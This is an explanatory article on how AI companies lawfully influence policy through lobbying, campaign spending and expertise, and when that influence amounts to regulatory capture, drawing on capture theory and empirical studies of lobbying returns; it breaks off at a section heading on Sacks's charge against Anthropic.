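# Lawful political influence by AI companies: lobbying, campaign money and regulatory capture

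## Lawful influence and the meaning of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry shifts public policy away from the public interest and toward its own. Scholars developed the idea by studying railroads, trucking, broadcasting and banking. It now comes up often in debates about artificial intelligence, because AI companies have become large political actors while many of the laws that will govern them are new or still unwritten. These companies include frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which train the most capable general-purpose models, and suppliers such as the chip designer Nvidia. The companies, their executives and their investors lobby, pay for election campaigns, offer expertise to governments that are short of it, and hire people from public office.

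AI companies can lawfully lobby and spend money on campaigns. This section asks whether they can get the laws they want this way, and when their success amounts to regulatory capture rather than ordinary advocacy. Some industry influence is unavoidable and even useful. Wei, Ezell and colleagues point out in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* that regulators need technical knowledge that the companies hold. If a company persuades a legislator to drop an unworkable rule, for example, it has influenced policy, but this isn't capture.

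### The legal channels

Paid lobbying is the most familiar channel in the United States. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 does not limit what a company may spend, but it requires lobbyists to register and to report each quarter how much money was involved and which issues they worked on. An employee who spends less than a fifth of their working time on lobbying does not have to register, so some people who shape a company's case do not appear on the register.

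Different rules apply to election money. A company may not give money from its own treasury to a candidate for federal office, but it may spend unlimited amounts on elections independently of candidates. The Supreme Court held in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) that the First Amendment protects such spending. A few months later, a federal appeals court extended the reasoning to donations that fund it. This opened the way for super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Super PACs must disclose their donors, but dark money groups generally do not have to. These groups are usually non-profits under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code, and the law does not allow politics to be their main purpose. If a dark money group gives to a super PAC, the public record lists the group but not the people behind it.

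Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI developers, executives and investors gave to industry-affiliated super PACs and dark money groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future is the best known of these super PACs. The report also argues for overturning the legal framework behind unlimited spending.

Companies also lobby through trade associations. An association reports its spending, but the reports do not break the total down by member or show whose view prevailed. Congressional committees also invite executives and company scientists to testify. The committee chooses the witnesses, and a knowingly false statement is a crime, but witnesses have no duty to volunteer information that hurts the company's case.

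After Congress passes a law, an agency often has to turn it into specific rules, which companies can try to influence through a process called notice and comment. The agency publishes a proposed rule, accepts written comments from anyone, and must consider them before it adopts a final version, though it does not have to follow them.

The last form of influence is the revolving door, the movement of people between government posts and the companies those posts affect. Federal law bars senior officials from lobbying their old agency for a year after they leave. It also bars former House members from lobbying Congress for one year and former senators for two. During that time, they can still advise a new employer on whom to call and what to say.

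### What the companies spend on lobbying

The latest full-year figures are for 2025. Most come from *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, in which Issue One, a group that campaigns against money in politics, analyzed federal disclosures. Anthropic's figure comes from Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top* (2026).

| Company | Federal lobbying, 2025 | Change from 2024 | Source |
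|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.29 million | up about 8% | Issue One |
| Alphabet (parent of Google) | $16.62 million | up nearly 12% | Issue One |
| Microsoft | $10.1 million | down 2% | Issue One |
| Nvidia | $4.95 million | nearly eight times as much | Issue One |
| Anthropic | $3.1 million | up more than 330% | Bloomberg Government |
| OpenAI | $2.99 million | up about 70% | Issue One |

OpenAI and Anthropic together spent less than a quarter of what Meta did, but the totals cover every subject a company lobbies on, and Meta has long lobbied on privacy and children's online safety. The newer companies are catching up. Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025 (Axios, *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights*, 2026). In the third quarter, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier, according to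 the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group (*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, 2026). Meta alone spent $5.9 million that quarter, the most of any Big Tech firm (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026).

These sums are a poor measure of influence. The three companies in POGO's count have reported about $37 million in federal lobbying since the start of 2024, roughly a fifth of the election money that Campaign Legal Center attributes to a wider set of AI donors. Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026) suggests that super PACs and gifts such as company donations to President Trump's White House ballroom may now be more effective than lobbying, because the White House has largely dictated AI policy.

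The amount a company spends on lobbying also doesn't show which way it pushed. Some of the companies favour more oversight, and Anthropic's lobbyists worked on AI safety standards and export controls. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, therefore overstated the case when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". A company that lobbies for stricter rules may be serving the public or itself, so its lobbying needs the same scrutiny as lobbying for lighter rules.

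### Why a small industry can beat a large public

The usual starting point is the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), which argues that small groups with large stakes are more likely to organise than large groups with small stakes. Suppose a rule takes one dollar a year from each of 100 million people and gives the money to five companies. Each company gains $20 million a year and will pay for lobbyists to protect it. No consumer will give up an afternoon to save a dollar, and each can hope that somebody else will object.

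George Stigler, another economist, built on this in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971). According to ProMarket (2021), Stigler took from Olson the conclusion that compact groups of producers will organise better than consumers, and argued that an industry acquires regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". The industry can offer politicians the votes and money they need in return for keeping out competitors. Stigler's examples included weight limits on trucks and state licensing of occupations. The article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, but it became the founding text of the idea.

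In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) applies almost the same argument to AI. Dickinson expects AI-specific statutes to favour large companies such as Google and Facebook, because those companies will shape them, and would rather leave the technology to general law on fraud, injury and contract. One weakness in applying the theory to AI is that AI companies disagree with one another. Olson's logic predicts that a compact group will organise, but not what happens when two compact groups want opposite laws.

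Groups can also influence an agency without offering it anything in return. In 2010, the legal scholar Wendy Wagner described "information capture", in which well-resourced groups overwhelm an agency with technical material that nobody else has the staff to answer, because the agency must take every submission into account. This can happen to an honest agency as easily as to a corrupt one. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of information capture in 2,664 substantive comments on 40 federal AI dockets (proposed rules and requests for information). They extracted each comment's cited sources and sorted the commenters by type. At equal length, comments from businesses contained less evidence than others, while universities, governments and civil society groups supplied more research and legal citations. This is evidence against the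 idea that comments alone produce information capture in AI. Citations in comments cannot show what companies convey in meetings or whose comments changed a rule.

Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, argues that regulators may also sincerely adopt an industry's outlook, which is even harder to document. They are more receptive to people they see as part of their own group, whose status they admire, or whom they know socially. Kwak was writing about bank regulators before the 2008 crisis, but the argument applies readily to AI, where companies employ many of the most admired researchers. Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024. Status came up as a channel of industry influence in seven of them, and agenda-setting, which is influence over what policymakers discuss in the first place, came up in 15.

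Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argue in "Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy" (2006) that lobbyists spend so much of their time with legislators who already agree with them because lobbying works as free staff labour. Legislators don't have time to work on every cause they support. Lobbyists bring them research, draft text and intelligence about who will vote which way, so they can do more on a cause than they otherwise could. This influence doesn't require changing a legislator's mind or buying a vote. AI seems a good fit for this model because Congress has little in-house expertise in it and the companies have a lot. "The demand for education about AI has shot through the roof," a lobbyist for the Business Software Alliance told Axios.

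### A test for capture

With so many routes to influence, it is tempting to look at who gained from a law and work backwards. Stigler recommended doing roughly that, reading a policy's purpose from its effects. The trouble is that every regulation moves money around, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue that this habit has produced far more accusations of capture than evidence of it, and they ask anyone who alleges capture to show three things:

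1. an account of the public interest, stated clearly enough that others can contest it and prove it wrong;
2. a shift of policy away from that public interest and toward the industry's;
3. deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

A rule can match an industry's wishes without being the result of regulatory capture. In an invented case, a ferry sinks, and the state then requires a place in a life raft for every passenger. The largest ferry company paid lobbyists to push for the rule and will profit from it, because it already carries enough rafts while two small rivals will have to buy them or close. But the accident investigators had recommended the same rule before the company began lobbying. On these facts, policy has not moved away from the public interest, and the company probably made no difference.

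In a second version of the case, the investigators' draft let small boats on sheltered routes carry cheaper floats that were just as safe there, but that exemption disappeared after the company's lobbyist sent the committee a revised text. The winner and the losers are the same as before, but this version has a stated standard, a departure from it and a traceable cause. The evidence that distinguishes the two versions is fairly routine: successive drafts, meeting dates, and wording that appears in a company's letter before it appears in the bill.

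Scholars have made this mistake in real cases. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission declined to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting, which suited the existing stations, and scholars long treated the decision as a classic example of capture. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, report that a re-examination of the record found essentially no evidence of capture. Every major interest group, including listeners, had backed the decision.

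Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when industry influence makes a regulation worse but the public still gains from having it, and strong when the public would be better off scrapping or replacing it. As a simplified example, suppose a rule has benefits of 100 and costs of 60. If capture causes a loss of 25, the public is still 15 ahead and the capture is weak. If the loss is 50, the public is 10 behind and the capture is strong. They suspect that most regulation suffers from weak capture and that strong capture is rare. If they are right, finding some capture in an AI law would usually be a reason to repair the law rather than repeal it.

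Stigler worried about entry-barrier capture, which produces rules that large incumbents can bear but new competitors cannot. Corrosive capture instead weakens, delays or prevents rules. Moss and Carpenter think the corrosive form is now probably more common, and most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed feared it more for AI, expecting weak regulation or none. Most of them also thought that nobody had yet captured US policy on general-purpose AI, but they were interviewed in early 2024, before most of the spending described above.

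Carpenter and Moss describe preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, as a favourite instrument of corrosive capture. Kwak gives a banking example. In 1992 a Californian, Barbara Smiley, sued Citibank over late fees that she said broke California law. During the case, the federal regulator of national banks proposed a rule that classed late fees as "interest". Under existing federal law, this meant Citibank's late fees had to comply only with the law of South Dakota, where it had put its credit card business because the rules there were favourable. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator. In 2003 the same regulator proposed wider preemption and received more than 2,700 comment letters. Excluding form letters, the vast majority opposed the proposal, but the regulator kept its core.

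It looks like a textbook case of capture, but Kwak stops short of calling it one. A reasonable person could have believed that freeing banks from fifty sets of fee limits would make credit cheaper, so what counts as the public interest is in dispute. Engstrom (2013) points out that any charge of capture requires a prior view of the public interest. This is a bigger problem for AI. When Wei and colleagues asked their interviewees what regulation of general-purpose AI should achieve, they got 14 goals, including innovation, competitiveness, privacy and the prevention of harm. Someone who thinks the main danger is a catastrophic accident will see capture in different laws than someone who thinks it is losing a technological race to China.

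*Regulatory Capture's Self-Serving Application*, a study of rulemaking at the US Food and Drug Administration, found that interest groups tended to call a process captured when they did not get their way. AI companies also accuse one another of regulatory capture, and Wei and colleagues doubt that some of these accusations are sincere.

The obvious objection to the three-part test is that it is too strict. Lobbyists rarely write down that they mean to harm the public, and most do not think they are harming it. Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard will miss some real capture, but consider this a smaller fault than the loose accusations it replaces. They still see some value in a case that falls short. If the record shows that companies pressed for a policy change and that policy changed, but not that the pressure caused the change, those two facts are established, but calling the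 case "capture" requires more evidence.

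## What research shows about lobbying, donations and policy

The hardest part of proving regulatory capture is showing that an industry's actions changed policy. Economists and political scientists have tried for decades to measure the effects of lobbying and donations, mostly in industries other than AI. They have found some good evidence that donors get better access to members of Congress, and weaker evidence that money changes laws. But companies can profit even from lobbying that rarely works, because the laws they try to influence are worth so much to them.

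It is hard to tell whether donations change votes, mainly because companies choose whom to support. Suppose an oil company donates to a senator who later votes for more drilling. The donation may have won the vote, or the company may have been helping to re-elect someone who already favored drilling. The company's choices can also hide a real effect. If it gives mainly to wavering senators, they will probably vote for drilling less often than committed supporters of drilling who got nothing, so the donations will look ineffective even if they worked.

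### Why companies don't give more

In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why there was so little money in American politics. Campaign spending that year was about $200 million, while government decisions were worth hundreds of billions. If donations bought policy that cheaply, companies would have had reason to give far more.

Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003), in *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, found the same gap between political donations and government spending a generation later. Defense contractors and people associated with them gave about $13 million to candidates and parties in 2000, when the government spent about $134 billion on defense procurement. Legal limits do not explain the gap. A political action committee (PAC), which collects voluntary donations from a company's staff or a group's members, could then give a candidate up to $10,000 per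 election cycle. Only 4% of PAC contributions to congressional candidates came near that limit, and 40% of Fortune 500 companies had no PAC.

One explanation is that donations don't buy much. Ansolabehere and colleagues reviewed nearly 40 studies of whether PAC money predicted how members of Congress voted. In about three out of four tests, the money had no statistically significant effect or seemed to make members less supportive. They also analyzed House votes from 1978 to 1994, using the US Chamber of Commerce's scores for how often each member voted its way. An extra $60,000 from corporate PACs was associated with a change of at most 2 points on a 100-point scale, while changing the party of a district's representative moved the score by more than 30 points. When they compared each member's scores only with that member's own scores in other years, the effect of money disappeared.

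"Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?" (2003) concludes that most political giving is closer to charity than to investment. The average individual donor in 2000 gave about $115, too little to buy a favour, and probably gave out of conviction or because a friend asked.

This explanation fits AI money in 2026 poorly. Ansolabehere and colleagues were writing before super PACs existed, when independent election spending by PACs was only about $20 million in the 2000 cycle. The $180 million that Campaign Legal Center attributes to AI donors is nine times as much, before adjusting for inflation, and much of it comes from people and companies whose businesses depend on the outcome. Some of them may also give out of conviction, but they give far more than $115. Votes are also a narrow measure of influence, because a company may want a bill stopped in committee or a clause removed, and neither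 would show up in a member's voting record.

### What donors get

Kalla and Broockman, in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), used a randomised experiment to avoid the problem that companies choose which politicians to support. In the summer of 2013, the liberal campaign group CREDO Action emailed 191 House members, all from one party, asking them to meet local supporters of a bill to ban a chemical. Everyone due to attend had donated to political campaigns, but the group described them as "local campaign donors" only to 64 randomly chosen offices and as "local constituents" to the other 127. The requests were otherwise the same.

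In eight of the 64 offices that heard about the donations (12.5%), the member or chief of staff agreed to attend the meeting, compared with three of the 127 others (2.4%). These numbers are small, but a gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. About half of the offices in each group agreed to a meeting of some kind, but visitors identified as donors met more senior people. The emails did not suggest that the visitors had given to that particular member, so some offices may have been thinking of future donations.

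The experiment provides little evidence about whether access changes policy. Only nine members signed on to the bill during the experiment, too few to detect an effect, and the proportions were equal in the two groups. *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, by Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez, tested how cities in five states handled public records requests and found no evidence that donors had greater access. The two results on access are compatible, because cities have a legal duty to answer records requests, while members of Congress can divide their time as they like.

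The head of a leading AI company can probably get a meeting without donating. Kalla and Broockman's finding may therefore matter more for the industry's investors and smaller firms, and for the critics who compete with them for officials' time.

### Whether the richer side wins

Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, asked whether the side with more money gets the policy it wants. They picked 98 issues at random from those that Washington lobbyists were working on and followed each for four years. The random selection matters because most earlier researchers had studied one or a few issues at a time, often prominent ones. The team's earlier paper, *Does Money Buy Power?* (2007), describes more than 300 interviews and data on more than 1,200 organisations.

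On about 60% of the issues, policy did not change. The side that spent more on lobbying won about half the time, and so did the side that gave more in campaign contributions. Overall, resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure.

One of the issues was a 3% federal tax on telephone bills, which Congress introduced in 1898 to help pay for the Spanish-American War. The telephone companies that wanted to abolish it had money, a former White House counsel as a lobbyist, nearly 100 allied groups and no organised opposition. The House passed their bill with only two votes against it. The Senate had other priorities and ran out of time, and by the next session the budget surplus that would have paid for the tax cut was gone. In another case, banks kept losing when they tried to stop credit unions from expanding, despite being far richer. Credit unions were popular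 and had the support of a federal agency.

Both sides of an issue also tend to have money. Rich companies often ally with poorer citizens' groups, which bring members and public legitimacy. A threatening campaign by one side gives the other a reason to organise.

The even split does not show that money is harmless. Existing policy reflects decades of lobbying, so a rich industry may be defending gains it made long ago. A study of live disputes also cannot count proposals that never become issues, perhaps because people know a powerful industry would fight them.

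In the 98 cases, the side defending existing policy had the clearest advantage. Some evidence from climate policy suggests that lobbying also works better for that side. Rode and a co-author studied the Waxman-Markey bill, a plan to cap greenhouse gas emissions that Congress considered in 2009 and 2010 but did not pass. They used prediction-market prices to estimate how much each company stood to gain or lose, and found that companies with more at stake lobbied more. Lobbying by companies expected to lose from the bill was significantly more effective than lobbying by those expected to gain, according to Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy*.

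For AI, this suggests that a company opposing a new law has an easier task than a company proposing one. Once a state has passed an AI law, however, a company that wants Congress to override it has the harder task, because it must get a bill through committees, both chambers and the president, and opponents can block it at any of those stages.

### How a small effect can still pay

If lobbying so often fails, it may seem odd that companies pay for it. The explanation is mostly arithmetic. Suppose a proposed AI rule would cost a company $1 billion and has a 30% chance of passing, and that lobbying can cut this to 28%. The rule's expected cost falls from $300 million to $280 million. The most the company should pay for the lobbying is therefore:

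0.02 × $1 billion = $20 million

The company breaks even if it spends $20 million on lobbying to shift the odds by two percentage points. If the same shift takes only $5 million, the company gains $15 million on average, a return of 300%. OpenAI and Anthropic each reported spending about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, across all subjects. Lobbying that shifted the odds by only a fifth of a percentage point would still be worth $2 million on this one rule.

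The lobbying hardly changes the rule's chances. Out of 100 such rules, 72 would fail with the lobbying and 70 without it. An observer who credited the lobbyists with each failure would be wrong 35 times out of 36. A company's victory is therefore weak evidence of capture on its own.

An effect of this size is also very hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of finding a fall from 30% to 28%, a researcher would need roughly 8,000 rules that companies had lobbied against and another 8,000 similar ones they had left alone. Baumgartner and colleagues studied 98 issues. Their results rule out that money reliably buys policy, but they don't rule out that it shifts the odds enough to be worth paying for.

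In *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2015), Kang tracked 538 energy policies that came before Congress in 2007 and 2008, counting each part of a bill that dealt with a single issue as a policy. Only 45 became law. Kang then estimated how much lobbying by the coal, oil and gas, nuclear and renewable industries had changed each policy's chances.

Lobbying changed a policy's chances of enactment by an average of 0.05 percentage points. Across all 538 policies, that adds up to about a quarter of one policy in two years. A group lobbying alone would have needed to spend $3 million or more to move a policy's chances by 1.2 points. Competition between groups cancelled about 20% of the direct effect. But a typical policy was worth more than $500 million to a group with a stake in it. Since 1.2% of $500 million is $6 million, a group that spent $3 million could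 double its money. Kang puts the average return at 137% to 152%.

These estimates depend on a model because companies disclose their total lobbying spending but not how much they spend on each policy. Kang assumed that each group keeps spending on a policy until another dollar would bring in only a dollar of benefit. If companies lobby out of habit or to reassure their shareholders, the estimates will be inaccurate. Kang also points out in *Lobbying can have a small effect on policy enactment* (2015) that the results do not mean a ban on lobbying would change little. Lobbyists may influence which policies Congress considers at all, and the study began with policies already introduced.

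The best-known estimate of the return on lobbying is far higher, at 22,000%. In 2004 Congress gave multinational companies a one-time chance to bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of at most 5.25%, instead of the normal 35%. *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* (Alexander, Mazza and Scholz, 2009) calculated that companies lobbying for this tax break saved more than $220 for every dollar they spent. Tax Research UK's *22,000%* (2009), which reposts a Kansas City news report, says that 93 companies spent about $283 million on lobbying and saved more than $62 billion. The drug company Eli Lilly spent $8.52 million and saved more than $2 billion, according to the University of Kansas's announcement, *Tax lobbying provides 22,000 percent return to multinational firms, KU researchers find* (2009).

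The ratio does not measure what the lobbying achieved, because it attributes the whole tax break to lobbying, as if Congress would certainly have done nothing otherwise. If lobbying raised the chance of the tax break by ten percentage points, the expected return was about $22 per dollar, not $220. The example is also a campaign that succeeded, and an average across all tax lobbying would have to include the failures. Any company with profits abroad could use the tax break whether or not it had lobbied, so Eli Lilly might have saved the same $2 billion by leaving the lobbying to others.

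Chen, Gunny and Ramanna (2014), in *Return on political investment in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004*, re-estimated the return by asking whether companies that increased their lobbying more also saved more. A company with large profits abroad had good reason both to lobby and to use the tax break, so a simple comparison would mislead. To separate the effect of lobbying from that of foreign profits, they used how conservative each company's closest ally in Congress was, which they thought was unrelated to those profits. They expected companies with conservative allies to need less lobbying for a tax cut. For the median company, each extra dollar of lobbying went with about $32 of tax savings, roughly a seventh of the earlier figure. They designed the method to give an upper bound.

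Even a return of $32 per dollar is extraordinary, but the circumstances were unusual. Large deficits had left little room for a corporate tax cut until the World Trade Organization ruled an American export subsidy illegal, and Congress expected to save about $50 billion by repealing it. More than fifty multinational companies then formed a coalition to argue that this tax break was the best use of the money. Being ready for such an opportunity may be a good part of what companies pay lobbyists for.

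*Lobbying and Taxes*, which covers all US companies with public financial statements, found that companies that spent more on lobbying in one year paid lower effective tax rates in the next. Lobbying probably works particularly well on corporate tax because a small change in wording can be worth billions to a company and few voters will hear about it.

### Issues that voters notice

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper argues that business tends to win on issues that voters ignore and is much more likely to lose on issues they follow closely. The main evidence comes from the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. The subject is technical and most voters have no interest in it, so politicians and journalists relied on corporate managers to explain it. Managers generally got the rules they wanted, which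 in some countries meant protection from hostile bids.

When an issue becomes prominent, politicians have more to gain from siding with voters against business. They also have more reason to learn the subject or find other advisers, so they rely less on the managers' expertise. This can happen even when business money is still available, because politicians want to keep their seats more than they want the money.

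People can support regulation of AI without it being a salient issue for them. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) cites a British survey in which 72% of respondents said they would need stronger regulation to feel comfortable with AI. People who hold that view may never think about it when voting. On Culpepper's argument, companies have little to fear from such a large majority until it affects how people vote.

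The theory predicts that AI companies will have the most influence over details, such as how much computing power brings a model under a law, what counts as a serious incident, how soon a company must report one, and who writes the technical standards. They should have the least influence over matters that directly affect ordinary voters, such as chatbots that harm children, lost jobs, or higher electricity bills near data centres. One bill can involve both kinds of issue, so a company might lose the public fight over whether to have a law but still get the definitions it wants with little public attention. People who followed only the headlines would then underestimate the company's influence.

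The theory also predicts that the companies' influence will shrink as voters pay more attention to AI, and that companies will prefer to have policy decided by agencies and standards bodies, which few voters watch. Companies could have the most influence over the rules for preventing catastrophic accidents, where a mistake would do the most harm, because these rules are highly technical and voters may not notice a weak one until after an accident.

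Culpepper's theory would be weakened if AI companies kept winning on issues at the top of the news, or kept losing on obscure clauses that they had all opposed. The companies must all have opposed the clause because the theory, like Olson's, cannot predict which company will win when two of them want opposite things. Companies can also try to change how much attention an issue gets, by paying for advertisements about a subject where they are popular or keeping quiet about one where they are not.

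### Lists of the industry's methods

No study has yet estimated lobbying's effect on AI policy, as Kang did for energy. The two most systematic studies of the AI industry's political methods list what companies do without measuring the results. In one of them, Wei and colleagues' interview study, agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, ordinary advocacy in 13, and academic capture, where companies shape research through funding and jobs, in ten. These counts don't measure how often companies use each method or how well it works.

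Birhane and colleagues searched 100 news articles for examples of capture, using their own list of 27 mechanisms in five categories. Twenty-five articles came from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum, and the other 75 were Reuters stories published around three international AI summits between late 2023 and early 2025. The team found 249 instances and judged that 11 articles contained none. The most common categories were attempts to shape public debate and the evasion or self-serving interpretation of existing laws. Companies and officials most often justified such behaviour by arguing that regulation stifles innovation, a claim that appeared in 16% of the articles.

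The count depends on how the team chose and read the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the researchers' forum but only 3% of the Reuters stories. Two people labelled each article separately, and in 35 of the 100 they agreed on none of the mechanisms. Settling these disagreements by discussion was reasonable, but another team might well have reached a different total.

The word "capture" is also too broad here. The 27 mechanisms include lobbying, private meetings, political contributions and sponsoring events, and each counts as a mechanism of capture wherever it appears. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, a private meeting would be some evidence of capture but not enough to establish it. The list mixes lawful influence with illegal conduct, such as bribery and disregard for existing laws.

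Birhane and colleagues say that their results cannot establish a causal effect on regulation. Suppose a company meets with legislators twenty times about each of two bills, and the legislators weaken one and pass the other unchanged. An expert would mention meetings as a method in both cases, and a newspaper article about either bill would add one instance to the count. To tell whether the meetings mattered, a researcher would need to know what the legislators were planning beforehand, or how they treated a similar bill that the company did not lobby on.

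## Licensing, voluntary commitments and rules that favour large developers

Companies usually lobby against rules, so when the head of OpenAI asked Congress in 2023 to license AI developers, many people looked for a hidden motive. Some suspected entry-barrier capture, in which large developers get rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. That suspicion fits some licence designs but fits poorly with later laws that exempt small developers. Others thought the companies were using talk of safety to get voluntary standards that they could write themselves. This view has better support, especially since September 2026, when six companies signed a White House accord that Meta's chief executive had reportedly drafted.

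### Altman's proposal

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023, six months after the company released ChatGPT. When Senator John Kennedy asked what rules the witnesses would write, Altman proposed a new agency that would license any AI effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. The agency would set safety standards, such as tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape its developer's control, and independent experts would audit models for compliance.

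Christina Montgomery of IBM, the other company witness, disagreed and wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Gary Marcus, an academic who often criticises OpenAI, supported an agency. In September 2023 the subcommittee's two leaders, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, published a framework for AI legislation that included licensing, but Congress did not enact it.

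By May 2025 Altman had changed position, telling another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI. This counts somewhat against the idea that the licence was a plan to shut out competitors, because OpenAI was much larger by then and had more to protect. But a company that expects Congress not to pass a strict law can also safely propose one and get credit for being responsible. Altman's testimony is compatible with either explanation.

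### What senators heard

The May hearing was the first of six that the subcommittee held on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) grouped statements from 15 hours of testimony into themes. Industry witnesses, and then senators, often expressed three beliefs: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop its development, and that American companies building it are advancing American values.

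Senators sometimes dropped the industry's own caveats. Altman said AI might one day help cure cancer, but that OpenAI's current systems "aren't yet capable of doing these things". At the next hearing, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". If senators absorb a company's outlook in this way, the result resembles the cultural capture Kwak described among bank regulators.

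The choice of witnesses gave the industry a good opportunity to influence the senators. Of the nine people who testified at the first three hearings, five worked for technology companies, and Leach classes two of the four academics as partly industry. But the study cannot show where the senators got their beliefs. In one of its examples, William Dally of Nvidia and Senator Cory Booker both say that the AI genie is out of the bottle. Booker said it at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker can't have picked it up from Dally's testimony.

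Leach also concludes that neither Altman nor Blumenthal would consider regulation that would slow AI down or limit the companies' power. But in 2023 both supported a licence that the government could revoke, which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion.

### How a rule can protect the companies that must obey it

According to the entry-barrier argument, a rule can benefit large companies because much of the cost of complying with it is fixed. A safety report takes about as many lawyers and engineers whether the company has a thousand customers or a hundred million. The cost therefore takes a larger share of a small company's revenue, and some small companies close, sell themselves to a larger one or never start. The remaining companies gain their customers. If a large company gains more from those customers than it spends on compliance, it profits from the rule and has a reason to ask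 for it.

Suppose that a rule costs every developer $5 million a year, and that each developer previously kept a fifth of its revenue as profit.

| | Large company | Start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $10 billion | $20 million |
| Profit before the rule | $2 billion | $4 million |
| Compliance cost | $5 million | $5 million |
| Cost as a share of revenue | 0.05% | 25% |
| Profit after the rule | $1.995 billion | loss of $1 million |

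The start-up closes, and half of its business, worth $10 million a year, goes to the large company. At the same profit margin, this earns the large company $2 million, which is less than the rule costs it. If three such start-ups close, it earns $6 million, which is $1 million more than the rule costs it.

The example leaves out the cost of building the product, which at the frontier is a far bigger barrier than compliance. Altman has said that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, cost more than $100 million to train. A company that can raise that much can probably afford $5 million for compliance. Start-ups that build smaller models or adapt other companies' models are most at risk, but only if the rule covers them.

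A licence could be a more serious barrier than a reporting rule, because the agency can refuse it or take a long time to decide. If a start-up has enough cash for 18 months, a six-month wait uses up a third of it. An established company can keep selling its existing models while it waits.

Altman did ask for small developers to be exempted, telling the senators that a new law should not stop innovation by smaller companies, open-source models and researchers working at a smaller scale. The effect of such an exemption would have depended on how Congress defined "small". Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a threshold set at today's frontier will cover many more models as the technology improves, including those of companies that may be unable to comply. Ball estimates that a given capability becomes about ten times cheaper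 each year. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to build today would cost $1 million in two years, and a licence tied to a fixed level of capability would soon apply to start-ups, even if lawmakers had not intended it to.

Congress could let the agency raise the threshold, but licensed companies would have a reason to lobby against raising it. A revenue threshold avoids this problem because a start-up stays exempt until it has grown, but it also exempts a small company with a dangerous model.

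### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983 Bruce Yandle, an economist then at the Federal Trade Commission, published "Bootleggers and Baptists", an article named after two groups that support bans on Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists support the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers support them because legal shops cannot compete with them that day. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to vote for the ban, while the bootleggers may contribute money. Yandle argued that regulation lasts when it has both kinds of supporter.

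The 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act are a well-known example. Power companies could have cut sulphur pollution cheaply by burning low-sulphur coal from the western states. But Congress effectively required new coal plants to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from the smoke, whatever coal they burned. Environmental groups backed the rule, as did eastern producers of high-sulphur coal, who would otherwise have lost customers. Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler argued in *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981) that the rule made clean air more expensive than necessary.

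Three weeks after Altman's testimony, Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, applied the idea to AI in the essay "Why AI Will Save the World". In this account, the Baptists are people who sincerely believe AI threatens humanity. The bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a cartel of approved AI companies, protected from start-ups and open-source software. Andreessen predicted that the bootleggers would get what they wanted, as big banks had after the 2008 financial crisis.

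Andreessen has an interest too, because his firm invests in start-ups that new rules might burden. The theory is also no test of whether the Baptists are right. Sulphur pollution was harmful, and the problem with the scrubber rule was a detail that cost the public money and helped eastern coal. In an AI law, the equivalent would be a clause that burdens small developers without making anyone safer, especially if a large developer had asked for it.

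### Sacks's charge against Anthropic

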